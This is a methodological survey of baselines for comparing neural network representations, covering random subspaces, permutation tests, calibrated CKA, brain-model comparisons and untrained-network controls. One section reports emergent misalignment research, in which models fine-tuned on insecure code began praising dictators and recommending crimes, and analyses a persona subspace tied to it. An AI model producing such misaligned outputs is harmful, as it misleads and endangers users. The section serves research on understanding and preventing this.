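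Gurnee and colleagues addressed this problem with a baseline. They replaced each layer's neurons in the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, then took the highest correlation again. The mixtures carry nearly the same information but don't preserve the individual neurons. There are as many candidates to search as before, so the baseline includes the inflation from matching. They subtracted this baseline from the original correlation and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the four other models, exceeded 0.5.

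Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but the neurons above it are active less often than the rest, have larger weights and usually have a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the same baseline and cutoff to GPT2-small at three points during training.

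In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. They found that 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

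Paulo and Belrose justified the standard by the two peaks in the distribution of cosines rather than by a random baseline. The missing baseline hardly matters for ruling out chance matches between random directions, because the best random match at this width and dictionary size has a cosine of only about 0.15. Chance matching also cannot explain the trend with size. Larger dictionaries offer more candidates, which would push similarity up, but they found that the shared fraction fell as dictionaries grew.

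With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these had explanations that predicted well when the features fired, so the unmatched features were not simply noise. Autoencoders trained with an older sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than the TopK autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose mainly used.

A high cosine can also come from shared initialization, which no random baseline would reveal. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched autoencoder features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 and found good agreement. The autoencoders' developers told them that every autoencoder had started from the same random seed, which may explain some of the agreement. Comparing autoencoders with different seeds would test this, but it would not show whether a network with random weights yields similar features.

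Two features can point in similar directions and still do different things in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass an output test, which compares the effects of editing each feature. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11.

Lan and colleagues' shuffled feature pairs are a harder test than random directions, because the shuffled data still contain the real features.

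### Why random directions are too easy to beat

The formulas for cosines and subspaces assume that every direction in the layer is equally likely. Real activations concentrate in a few directions, and anything a researcher extracts from them may too. The squared cosine between two unrelated, centered activation vectors averages roughly one over the effective dimension, not 1/d. If a layer of width 5,120 varied equally in 20 directions and not in the others, two unrelated 4-dimensional subspaces drawn from its activations would have an average overlap of 4/20, or 0.2. That is 256 times the value for random subspaces of the full layer.

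The similarity of the best match also rises when features occupy fewer dimensions. If 16,384 random features occupied only 100 of a layer's 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of nearly 0.4 instead of 0.14. Paulo and Belrose give examples in this range. One matched pair has a similarity of 0.44, three times the random level for their dictionary, but one feature responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. They chose such examples to show features with good explanations but no counterpart, so these pairs are not typical. They still show that two features can exceed the random level without being equivalent.

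Some of the concentration comes from individual dimensions with unusually large means and variances. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided every dimension by its standard deviation because these "rogue dimensions" would otherwise dominate any estimated subspace. This equalises the variances but leaves correlations between dimensions, so the data can still be concentrated in some directions.

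Circuits have a similar problem because some edges appear in circuits for many tasks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edges each have an 80% chance of appearing in any circuit, and the other 950 each have a 6.3% chance. Circuits still contain 100 edges on average, but two unrelated circuits now share about 36 edges instead of 10, including 32 of the 50 frequent ones. The Jaccard score rises from 0.05 to about 0.22. In general, expected overlap is the sum of the squared selection probabilities, which is lowest when all edges are equally likely.

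A better baseline preserves these inequalities. For directions, a researcher can draw random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, as *What Would Falsify It?* does. For circuits, they can draw edges in proportion to how often the method selects them, or compare circuits for tasks that should have nothing in common.

### A persona subspace in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things other than code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Since the training examples were nearly identical, the models seemed to respond to what the code implied about its author.

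Nadaf looked for a representation of such an author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, by attributing the same text to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The texts were the model's own answers to 12 questions in each of four topics: medicine, finance, sports and code. Because the text is the same, the change in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Each topic's persona subspace pools these changes over 24 layers.

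Persona overlap ranges only from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs of topics, so the average of 0.513 does not depend on one close pair. But that average lies between the overlaps for style subspaces (0.801) and subject-matter subspaces (0.455), and all three are over 580 times the random value of 0.00078.

A permutation test compared persona with style by pooling the subspaces of both kinds, relabelling them at random and recalculating the difference in overlap. The p-value for persona overlapping more than style was 0.9885, so the test gave no evidence that persona is unusually consistent across topics. Nadaf argues that the comparison is unfair because the difference between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine as in code, so style subspaces will overlap across topics whether or not persona is just a kind of style.

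The case for a distinct persona structure therefore rests on the overlap of 0.182 between persona and style. Nadaf computed it from two 8-dimensional cores, one for persona and one for style, each combining the four topics. Randomly relabelled cores rarely overlap so little (p = 0.0149). Four topics allow only 70 relabellings, so the p-value could hardly have been lower.

The two cores share one or two directions to a large extent and the rest barely at all, which the average does not show. The eight squared cosines average 0.182 and so total 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two cosines are appreciable. The score weights all eight directions equally, although a few of them account for most of the variation in the persona contrast. If the shared directions are among those few, 0.182 understates how much of the persona signal is style.

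Interventions give stronger evidence that the subspace matters. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, as rated by another language model. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, raised the rate from 0 to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

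These controls have the same weakness as the random overlap baseline. A random subspace contains very little of the model's activity, so removing it disturbs almost nothing. Nadaf notes that the study lacks a control matched for the amount of activity removed. The intervention also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad adviser. The subspace it removed overlaps with a direction linked to the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part outside that direction still prevented misalignment, so the effect does not depend on removing that direction.

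Elsewhere the study uses better baselines. For example, fine-tuning three models on different kinds of bad advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. The formula for random directions gives a chance level of 0.014. Nadaf instead ran the same analysis on random weight changes of matched size and obtained 0.11, about eight times as high. The difference arises because subtracting a component common to all three models leaves their remainders correlated. The observed similarity easily exceeds both baselines.

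In another test, a random baseline would have been misleading. Nadaf measured the cosine between the first training step on insecure code and the change in weights that most favours misaligned answers. It was 0.0192, thousands of times the value for a random direction, but the first step on ordinary, harmless chat scored higher, at 0.0233. Nadaf therefore relies on a paired comparison between the insecure code and the same code framed as teaching material, which shows a small but consistent difference.

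Nadaf concludes that narrow fine-tuning uses a persona structure that existed before the fine-tuning and is distinct from style, though partly stylistic. The interventions support the claim that fine-tuning uses an existing structure, for this one model. The evidence that the structure is distinct from style is weaker, because different persona or style prompts could move the boundary between the two. The overlap of 0.513 adds little to either claim, because it mainly shows that the persona prompts have a consistent effect across topics.

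### Other studies with random-subspace baselines

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) compared five categories of requests that models tend to refuse, such as copyright violations and scams, representing each category by a 2-dimensional subspace. The raw overlaps were high. Because all the categories shared the decision to comply or refuse, the researchers removed the two directions most closely tied to that decision. Average overlap was then 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0006 for random subspaces.

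Some of the remaining overlap may come from the prompts, because every category used the same pair of instructions, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to follow safety policies. Applying these instructions to harmless requests would show how much they contribute. Sharma and colleagues found that overlap did not reliably predict how strongly removing one category's subspace affected another category.

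Random subspaces can have low similarity by one measure and substantial similarity by another. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the answer the model would choose, and treated each probe's weights as a subspace. Random subspaces were almost perpendicular, with a mean angle of 88.7°. But the CKA between the model's activations projected onto two random subspaces reached about 0.2. The actual probes had CKA scores of 0.4 to 0.8, so chance could account for up to half of the lowest score.

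Small samples probably explain little of this baseline. The projections have at most four dimensions, so with a few hundred questions, unrelated data would score no more than 0.02 by Shi and colleagues' formula. The more likely cause is that both projections come from the same activations. If a few directions dominate those activations, even random projections will capture the same variation. A rough calculation gives an expected CKA of k/(γ + k + 1) for two random k-dimensional projections of activations with effective dimension γ. With k = 4, a baseline of 0.2 corresponds to an effective dimension of about 15.

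Riemenschneider and Frank used independently trained networks as a second baseline, more informative than the random one. They trained small networks to do modular arithmetic in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. Within a network, the subspaces that held the answers in the two languages had a mean cosine of 0.944. Between independently trained networks, the mean was 0.216, barely above the random baseline of 0.211, so learning the same task does not by itself produce the overlap. However, the representations of the same number in the two languages were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.015, so two subspaces can coincide even when their contents are arranged differently.

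A ratio to chance is a poor guide to the size of an effect, as Houghton and colleagues' results show. They split the representation of a word such as "walk" into a part common to all its uses, a part common to all nouns or all verbs, and a remainder specific to the combination. They compared each overlap with 200 random subspaces. The part common to all uses of a word overlapped with the direction separating nouns from verbs at 4 to 13 times chance, but the overlap was less than 0.7%. The remainder overlapped with the other two parts at a similar 3.5 to 11 times chance, but the overlap was 7% to 24%.

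Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, used two real reference groups as baselines instead of random subspaces. They studied seven categories of unsafe content in an image generator's text encoder to see whether a filter could treat them as one. They compared the overlap among these categories with the overlap among groups of dog breeds, which are related, and among harmless categories with no common theme. The overlap among the unsafe categories was similar to that among the unrelated ones.

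They also estimated a category's subspace twice, from separate sets of 5, 10 or 20 words. The angles between the two estimates were large for the smallest sets and shrank as they added words. With few examples, then, even two estimates of the same subspace have an overlap well below 1.

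## Tests that shuffle the pairing of samples

Formulas for chance overlap usually assume that every direction or edge is equally likely, which is rarely true of real networks. With two representations of the same inputs, a researcher can measure the chance level without this assumption by shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score. Shuffling preserves each matrix's outliers, correlated columns and dominant directions, and removes only the correspondence between the rows of the two matrices.

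### The test and its p-value

The researcher first computes the score s for the correct pairing of X and Y. They then put the rows of Y in a random order, recompute the score, and repeat this K times with a new order each time. If b of the K shuffled scores are at least as high as s, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

If three of 200 shuffled scores reach the observed one, p is 4/201, or about 0.02.

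Each 1 in the formula stands for the correct pairing. If the two representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is no different from a random one, so s is equally likely to have any of the K + 1 ranks among the scores. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(K + 1).

Many researchers report b/K instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% cutoff, unrelated data pass 9.5% of the time. The error shrinks as K grows, but it still matters when a study runs many tests. If 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each and none has any effect, about 30 will still have a p-value of exactly 0, which stays significant under any correction for multiple tests. Testing every feature in a large sparse autoencoder this way would cause the same problem.

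*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the shuffled arrangements all differ from each other and from the original. Researchers usually draw shuffles independently, so repeats are possible, and the formula then gives a p-value slightly above the exact one. With hundreds of inputs, repeats practically never happen.

With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so K limits how many tests a study can correct for. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of tests, would require a p-value of at most 0.000245 and therefore at least 4,079 shuffles per pair. They used 500 shuffles and instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling this rate does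 not require such small p-values when many pairs are significant.

### When the samples are not interchangeable

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that if the two representations are unrelated, every pairing of their rows must be as likely as the correct one. Groups of related inputs violate this condition.

Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 templates, and gives them to two unrelated networks whose activations depend only on the template. Each representation has an effective dimension of 10. The data effectively contain only 50 distinct inputs, so Shi and colleagues' formula gives a chance-level CKA of 10/49, or 0.20. Shuffling all the rows freely breaks up the templates and treats the prompts as 1,000 separate inputs, which lowers the chance level to 10/999, or 0.01. A score of 0.20 would then look highly significant, even though it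 is what chance would produce.

Restricted permutations solve this problem by keeping related samples together. If the researcher shuffles whole templates, the null scores average 0.20, as they should. Shuffling only within templates instead tests whether the networks similarly represent the differences between prompts that share a template. Any similarity in how they represent the templates themselves then raises both the null scores and the observed score.

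*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) tested restricted shuffling on simulated families of twins and siblings. Free shuffling gave too many false positives when relatives resembled each other in both variables being compared, but not when they resembled each other in only one. Two networks that process the same prompts will usually meet the first condition, because each is likely to represent prompts from the same template similarly. Restricted shuffling kept the false-positive rate at 5%, but it detected real effects slightly less often than free shuffling did on independent data.

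Winkler and colleagues then tested whether body size was associated with the thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people from the Human Connectome Project, many of them siblings. When they shuffled the data freely, four small brain regions showed significant associations, even after correction for testing the whole brain. None remained significant when they restricted the shuffles to preserve family structure.

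Repeated stimuli need the same treatment as templates. If an experiment shows each image ten times, the shuffle should keep the ten responses together, or the researcher can average them first. In a text or a brain recording, consecutive samples resemble each other, so a researcher can cut the series into long stretches and shuffle those. The test is then only approximate, because samples on either side of a cut are still related. There are also fewer possible arrangements. Four conversations of equal length have only 24 orders, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, however many tokens they contain.

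### Calibrated scores

A p-value measures the evidence for a relationship but not its size. To describe size, Gröger and colleagues rescale the score. They pool the observed score with the K shuffled ones and use the 95th percentile of the pool as a threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores in ascending order. The calibrated score is

max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s_max is the highest value the score can take, which is 1 for CKA. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1.

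Suppose two representations have a true CKA of 0.25. With 4,096 columns and 1,024 inputs, their standard CKA is about 0.85. Shuffled scores at that size cluster tightly around 0.80, so the threshold is also about 0.80 and the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. With 64 columns, the standard CKA is 0.29 and the threshold is about 0.06, so the calibrated score is again close to 0.25.

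The calibrated score also depends on the scale of the original measure. If a raw score is 0.36 and its threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15. If the researcher takes the square root of every score, the raw score becomes 0.6, the threshold becomes 0.5, and the calibrated score rises to 0.20. The p-value stays the same because the square root doesn't change how the scores rank. A calibrated score of 0.2 on one measure therefore need not indicate as much similarity as 0.2 on another.

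### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Comparing every layer of one 32-layer network with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores, and many studies report only the highest. Gröger and colleagues prove that for M pairs of unrelated layers, the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average null score, σ describes how widely the scores scatter and C is a constant of at most 3. The proof does not require the pairs to be independent. The growth is slow. Going from 32 to 80 layers in both networks raises the number of pairs from 1,024 to 6,400, but √(log M) by only 12%.

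Debiasing does not remove the inflation that comes from selecting the highest score. Debiased CKA averages zero for each unrelated pair, but the highest score among 1,024 independent pairs would be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. By Shi and colleagues' variance formula, that is a CKA of 0.25 with 20 inputs, 0.05 with 100 and less than 0.005 with 1,024. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which lowers these figures, although a skewed null distribution can raise them.

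Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not help either. At a 5% threshold, about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs exceed their own thresholds by chance, and taking the maximum selects the most extreme of them.

The solution is to include the selection step in the test. For each shuffle, the researcher applies one random order to all layers of the second network, recomputes the score for every layer pair and records the highest. The maxima from the K shuffles form the null distribution for the observed maximum. Westfall and Young published this method, known as maxT, in 1993. Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the five best pairs, using the same calibration formula.

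Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Separate shuffles would make the null scores vary more independently than the real ones. The null maximum would then usually be too high, and the researcher could miss a real match. The method still requires exchangeable samples. Winkler and colleagues' four brain regions had survived a correction for searching the whole brain, but the shuffles used for that correction ignored family structure.

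Recomputing the similarity score for each shuffle can be quick. Shuffling the inputs only rearranges a Gram matrix, so the researcher needs to calculate it just once per layer. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took Gröger and colleagues 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Canonical correlations and Procrustes distances take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

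Gröger and colleagues' project page illustrates how the two kinds of inflation add up. With 128 inputs and roughly 256 columns, unrelated representations average 0.669 on standard CKA. Searching many layer pairs adds 0.156, for a total of 0.825, while the calibrated score is 0. But the 0.156 comes from the formula for the upper bound. For independent Gaussian noise of this size, the standard deviation of CKA is only about 0.004, so the best of 1,000 independent pairs would exceed the average by about 0.01, which is far less than the inflation from width here.

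### Tests on simulated data

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of unrelated matrices with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns. They drew the entries from Gaussian distributions and from heavier-tailed ones (Student-t and Laplace), which produce extreme values more often. With 200 shuffles and a 5% cutoff, calibrated scores stayed at zero for all the measures they tried, including CKA, canonical correlations, neighbour overlap and Procrustes similarity. The false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

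They also added a shared signal to see whether the test would detect it. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal got stronger. A signal spread over five or ten directions remained detectable at higher noise levels than one confined to a single direction. When noise completely masked the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

The layer-search test used pairs of synthetic networks with 2 to 128 unrelated layers, each eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The highest CKA rose with the number of layers, both for raw scores and for scores calibrated separately for each pair of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this rise.

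The rows in all these simulations were independent, so they were exchangeable by design. The results confirm that the procedure works under its own assumptions, but they don't show whether it works for prompts from shared templates or for tokens from one text.

The choice of rescaling made little difference. Subtracting the average null score, with or without dividing by the remaining range, also brought unrelated data to the right baseline. Expressing scores in standard deviations above the null average worked less well because the null distribution of a bounded score can be skewed.

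Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA in simulations with 1,024 inputs. For noise that varies equally in every direction, the raw score rises towards 1 as width increases. Calibration removes this effect by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing the result by 1 minus the chance level.

The two methods differ more in small samples because the calibration threshold is a high percentile of the null distribution, not its average. With 20 inputs, the threshold corresponds to a debiased CKA of roughly 0.13. If the true value is 0.1, debiased CKA will scatter widely around it, while the calibrated score will usually be 0. Debiased CKA is better for averaging over many small comparisons. Calibration does more to keep readers from mistaking noise for similarity, and it also works for scores that have no debiased version.

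### Shuffled brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues used shuffling to show how badly standard CKA can mislead in comparisons of brains and networks. Their random tables had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed at zero over that range, while Smilde and colleagues' approximation predicts that standard CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71.

They then analyzed brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. Three people had seen 720 of the pictures in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Three others had recordings for 1,854 pictures from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The analysis used 39 MEG sensors near the visual cortex. It compared both sets of recordings with the layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, the second of which imitates the stages of the mammalian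 visual system.

Each comparison had three versions: correctly paired recordings, recordings with shuffled rows, and random numbers in a table of the same size. With standard CKA, even the random numbers scored high. Shuffled fMRI recordings scored only slightly below correctly paired ones, and shuffled MEG recordings scored the same as correctly paired ones. Scores rose from early to late layers in both the paired and shuffled data. Without the shuffled version, a researcher could have concluded that the primary visual cortex works like the later layers of a network.

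Debiased CKA was zero for random numbers and shuffled recordings. It was slightly positive for the paired fMRI data, but not for the paired MEG data. It also showed that early visual areas matched early layers best and later areas matched later layers best, a pattern that earlier studies had reported but standard CKA had hidden.

Murphy and colleagues also shuffled between 0 and 100% of the rows. Similarity between the primary visual cortex and the first layers of ResNet18 fell gradually as the shuffled share rose. Shuffling made no difference for a region that responds to scenes, where debiased CKA had found no similarity.

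Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA combines a response to the particular pictures with a general structure that brain recordings share. Shi and colleagues' formula offers a simpler account of the second part. The average shuffled score depends only on the number of inputs and the two effective dimensions, so it does not require any resemblance between brains and networks. This would also explain why random numbers scored higher than shuffled recordings, since neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the recordings' effective dimension. For a network layer with an effective dimension of 20 over 720 pictures, random numbers for 1,000 voxels would give a CKA of about 0.13, while shuffled recordings with an effective dimension of 20 would give about 0.03. Murphy and colleagues found that giving the random numbers the same means and standard deviations as the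 real voxels made no difference, presumably because this does not reproduce the correlations between voxels.

Murphy and colleagues used five shuffles per participant, which is enough to estimate an average chance level but cannot give a p-value below 1/6. The variance formula for debiased CKA gives a null standard deviation of about 0.002 with 720 pictures and 0.0008 with 1,854, so even small positive scores can be clear evidence of a match. The missing MEG signal is therefore unlikely to be due to too few pictures. They suspect noise in the recordings and think that different preprocessing might reveal a match.

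### Other baselines in brain research

Neuroscientists more often use representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each of two systems, they build a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of stimuli or task conditions. They then correlate the two tables. Gröger and colleagues found that the RSA score of unrelated data stays near zero at every width, so RSA largely avoids the dimension problem. But the tables themselves can be biased.

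Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analysed fMRI recordings from a decision task with 16 conditions. The similarity table for the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to show that activity there grouped the conditions as the task does. The same analysis of white noise produced nearly the same table. The noise table's entries for different pairs of conditions explained 84% (±12 points) of the variance in the fMRI table's entries.

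The similarity came from the estimation step. The fMRI signal peaks about six seconds after neural activity, so the responses to successive conditions overlap, and a regression has to separate them. Noise that affects one condition's estimate then also affects the next condition's estimate. Conditions that often follow each other therefore have related errors, so the similarity table reflects the order of the task. The problem is worse in real recordings because fMRI noise is correlated over time.

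Shuffling the condition labels afterwards would not reveal this bias, because the bias makes the conditions non-exchangeable. If a researcher compared the table with a model based on task order, the correct labels would fit much better than shuffled ones, even for white noise. A suitable null has to go through the whole analysis, as Cai and colleagues' white noise did.

Cross-validated distances reduce such biases by using separate scanning runs. An ordinary squared distance between two activity patterns is too large on average because squaring the noise always gives a positive number. With 100 voxels and a noise variance of 1, two conditions with identical true patterns have an average squared distance of 200. The cross-validated version multiplies each voxel's difference between conditions in one run by its difference in another run, then sums the products. Noise from separate runs is independent,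 so the products average zero when the true patterns are identical. Like debiased CKA, the result can be negative.

Cai and colleagues consider comparisons across runs only a partial solution. One reason is that some studies need to compare conditions within a run. Their method estimates the similarity structure directly from the raw recordings, without first estimating a pattern for each condition. This greatly reduces the bias, but some remains when the signal is very weak.

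Comparisons between language models and brains have a related problem. A model's brain score measures how well a regression on its activations predicts brain recordings from people reading or listening to the same text. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined datasets that earlier studies had split at random into training and test sets. Brain activity changes slowly, so under a random split a test sample often resembles training samples recorded close to it in time. A trivial feature that captured only this similarity predicted the recordings better than language models did and accounted for most of the variance that the models explained.

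Feghhi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on continuous stretches of data. Freely shuffling the pairing of text and recordings would not have exposed the problem, just as shuffling labels does not expose near-duplicate prompts in a probe's test set.

They also examined untrained language models, whose surprisingly high brain scores had led some researchers to argue that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like. Two simple features, sentence length and position in the text, accounted for all the brain activity that the untrained models explained. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found, however, that training consistently raised the fMRI scores of three types of language model.

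*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) makes the stronger claim of specificity in its title. Shuffling the pairs cannot support this claim, which needs a matched control such as a model trained on sequences other than human language.

Some recent work still relies on free shuffling. In *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence*, Wang, Hu and Zhang (2026) used RSA to compare MEG recordings with a language model's text embeddings. Shuffling the pairs gave p < 0.001 for the full vocabulary of one dataset and p < 0.05 for the 15 most frequent words of another. They concluded that MEG signals preserve a semantic structure like that of the text embeddings.

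There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. Each word's recording lasts three seconds, so the recordings of neighbouring words overlap in continuous speech, and the paper does not describe a restricted shuffle. More importantly, RSA compared the text embeddings with the output of an encoder that Wang and colleagues had trained to map MEG signals onto those same embeddings, rather than with the raw MEG signals. A significant result therefore shows that the encoder learned something about the pairing, but not that the brain's own similarity structure resembles the model's.

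### What a small p-value leaves open

With enough samples, even a tiny similarity is statistically significant. A debiased CKA of 0.01 with 1,024 inputs is about seven null standard deviations above zero, and a permutation test would almost always give the smallest p-value possible with K permutations. All 204 of Gröger and colleagues' pairs of vision and language models were significant at the 5% level on both CKA and neighbour overlap, and most reached the minimum p-value of 0.002. The p-values therefore could not show whether larger models are more alike, which was the question being studied.

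Shuffled pairs are also a weak baseline when the samples differ in obvious ways. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, had one AI model describe images in words and another recreate them from the descriptions. The new images resembled their originals much more than they resembled 100 randomly chosen images. This shows that the descriptions carry some information, but a description that named only the main object might pass this test too. Comparing each new image with other images of the same kind of object would show how much detail the descriptions preserve.

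A significant score can reflect only part of what two networks compute. *Representation Biases* describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. Both features had the same role in the network's final output, but the easy one carried far more of the variance in the layer before the output. CKA and RSA give more weight to directions with more variance. Two networks could therefore score well above their permutation null because they share the easy features, even if they handle the hard ones differently.

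A small p-value also doesn't show that training produced the similarity, since untrained image networks that process the same pictures can also score above a permutation null. Gröger and colleagues found calibrated scores of zero for pairs of unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has little structure for both networks to preserve, unlike photographs and sentences.

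## Untrained networks as a baseline

Untrained networks can pass a permutation test because random weights preserve much of the similarity between inputs. If two photographs look alike, two random networks will usually both represent them as similar.

### Why random weights preserve similarity

Suppose each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, with independent random weights. The similarity of two inputs in this layer is the dot product of their outputs. Over many outputs, the terms that pair different input coordinates nearly cancel, and the rest is proportional to the dot product of the original inputs. The layer's Gram matrix is therefore close to a multiple of the inputs' Gram matrix, and the same holds for any other wide random layer.

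The formula for random projections gives two random layers of width d a CKA of about d/(γ + d + 1) with unlimited data, where γ is the effective dimension of the inputs. For a width of 4,096 and an effective dimension of 20, this is 0.995, while shuffling 1,024 inputs would give about 0.02. Debiasing leaves the 0.995 almost unchanged because it is the true value and contains no finite-sample bias. If the inputs varied equally in 100,000 directions, the true value would be only 0.04, so a test that uses noise as input can miss the high similarity between random layers.

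Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a very wide random ReLU layer, two inputs of equal length whose cosine is c end up with a cosine of

(√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c) / π

Perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.32 after one such layer and 0.87 after ten. All representations move closer together, but the output cosine always rises with the input cosine c, so the most similar pairs of inputs stay the most similar. Two such networks would therefore be almost identical under RSA with rank correlations, at any depth.

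### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues first posted in December 2025, describes a similar experiment on a language model. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over each sentence and computed the principal components of every layer. They then correlated each component with the sentences' sentiment and marked every correlation whose p-value was below 0.05, deliberately not correcting for multiple comparisons. With 300 sentences, a correlation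 of 0.11 meets that threshold. About one unrelated component in 20 meets it by chance, so twelve layers with 50 components each would produce about 30 chance findings. A simple probe trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

These two results have different causes. Méloux and colleagues expect that correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations. They class these as estimation error, along with variation across seeds and datasets. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. In those cases the measurement doesn't match the claim, as when a researcher assumes that a network computes sentiment because sentiment can be read from it.

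Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on many randomised networks. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffles. They used 100 random networks per task, which is enough to test a single layer, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require at least 239.

BERT's sentiment probes did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Its part-of-speech probes, tested on 500 sentences, significantly beat that baseline only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already in the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and remains after passing through random layers.

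A third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. The trained blocks have clearly learned something about geography, but most of the information the probe could decode was already in the embeddings.

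Beating random networks does not show that an explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper problem to be non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. For example, two incompatible circuits could both do better than every random network.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the model's original weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As another control, they ran the trained model with a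 new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so no token had a consistent representation.

To score the features, a language model wrote an explanation of each one from the texts that activated it most, then judged, using only the explanation, whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves used to compute these scores overlapped for the trained and random models, while the control with inconsistent embeddings stayed near chance. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

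The overlap depends on the model and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers found that automated scores separated trained models from random ones well. Another study found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because meaningful concepts in language, such as "serendipitous", are usually rare, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be.

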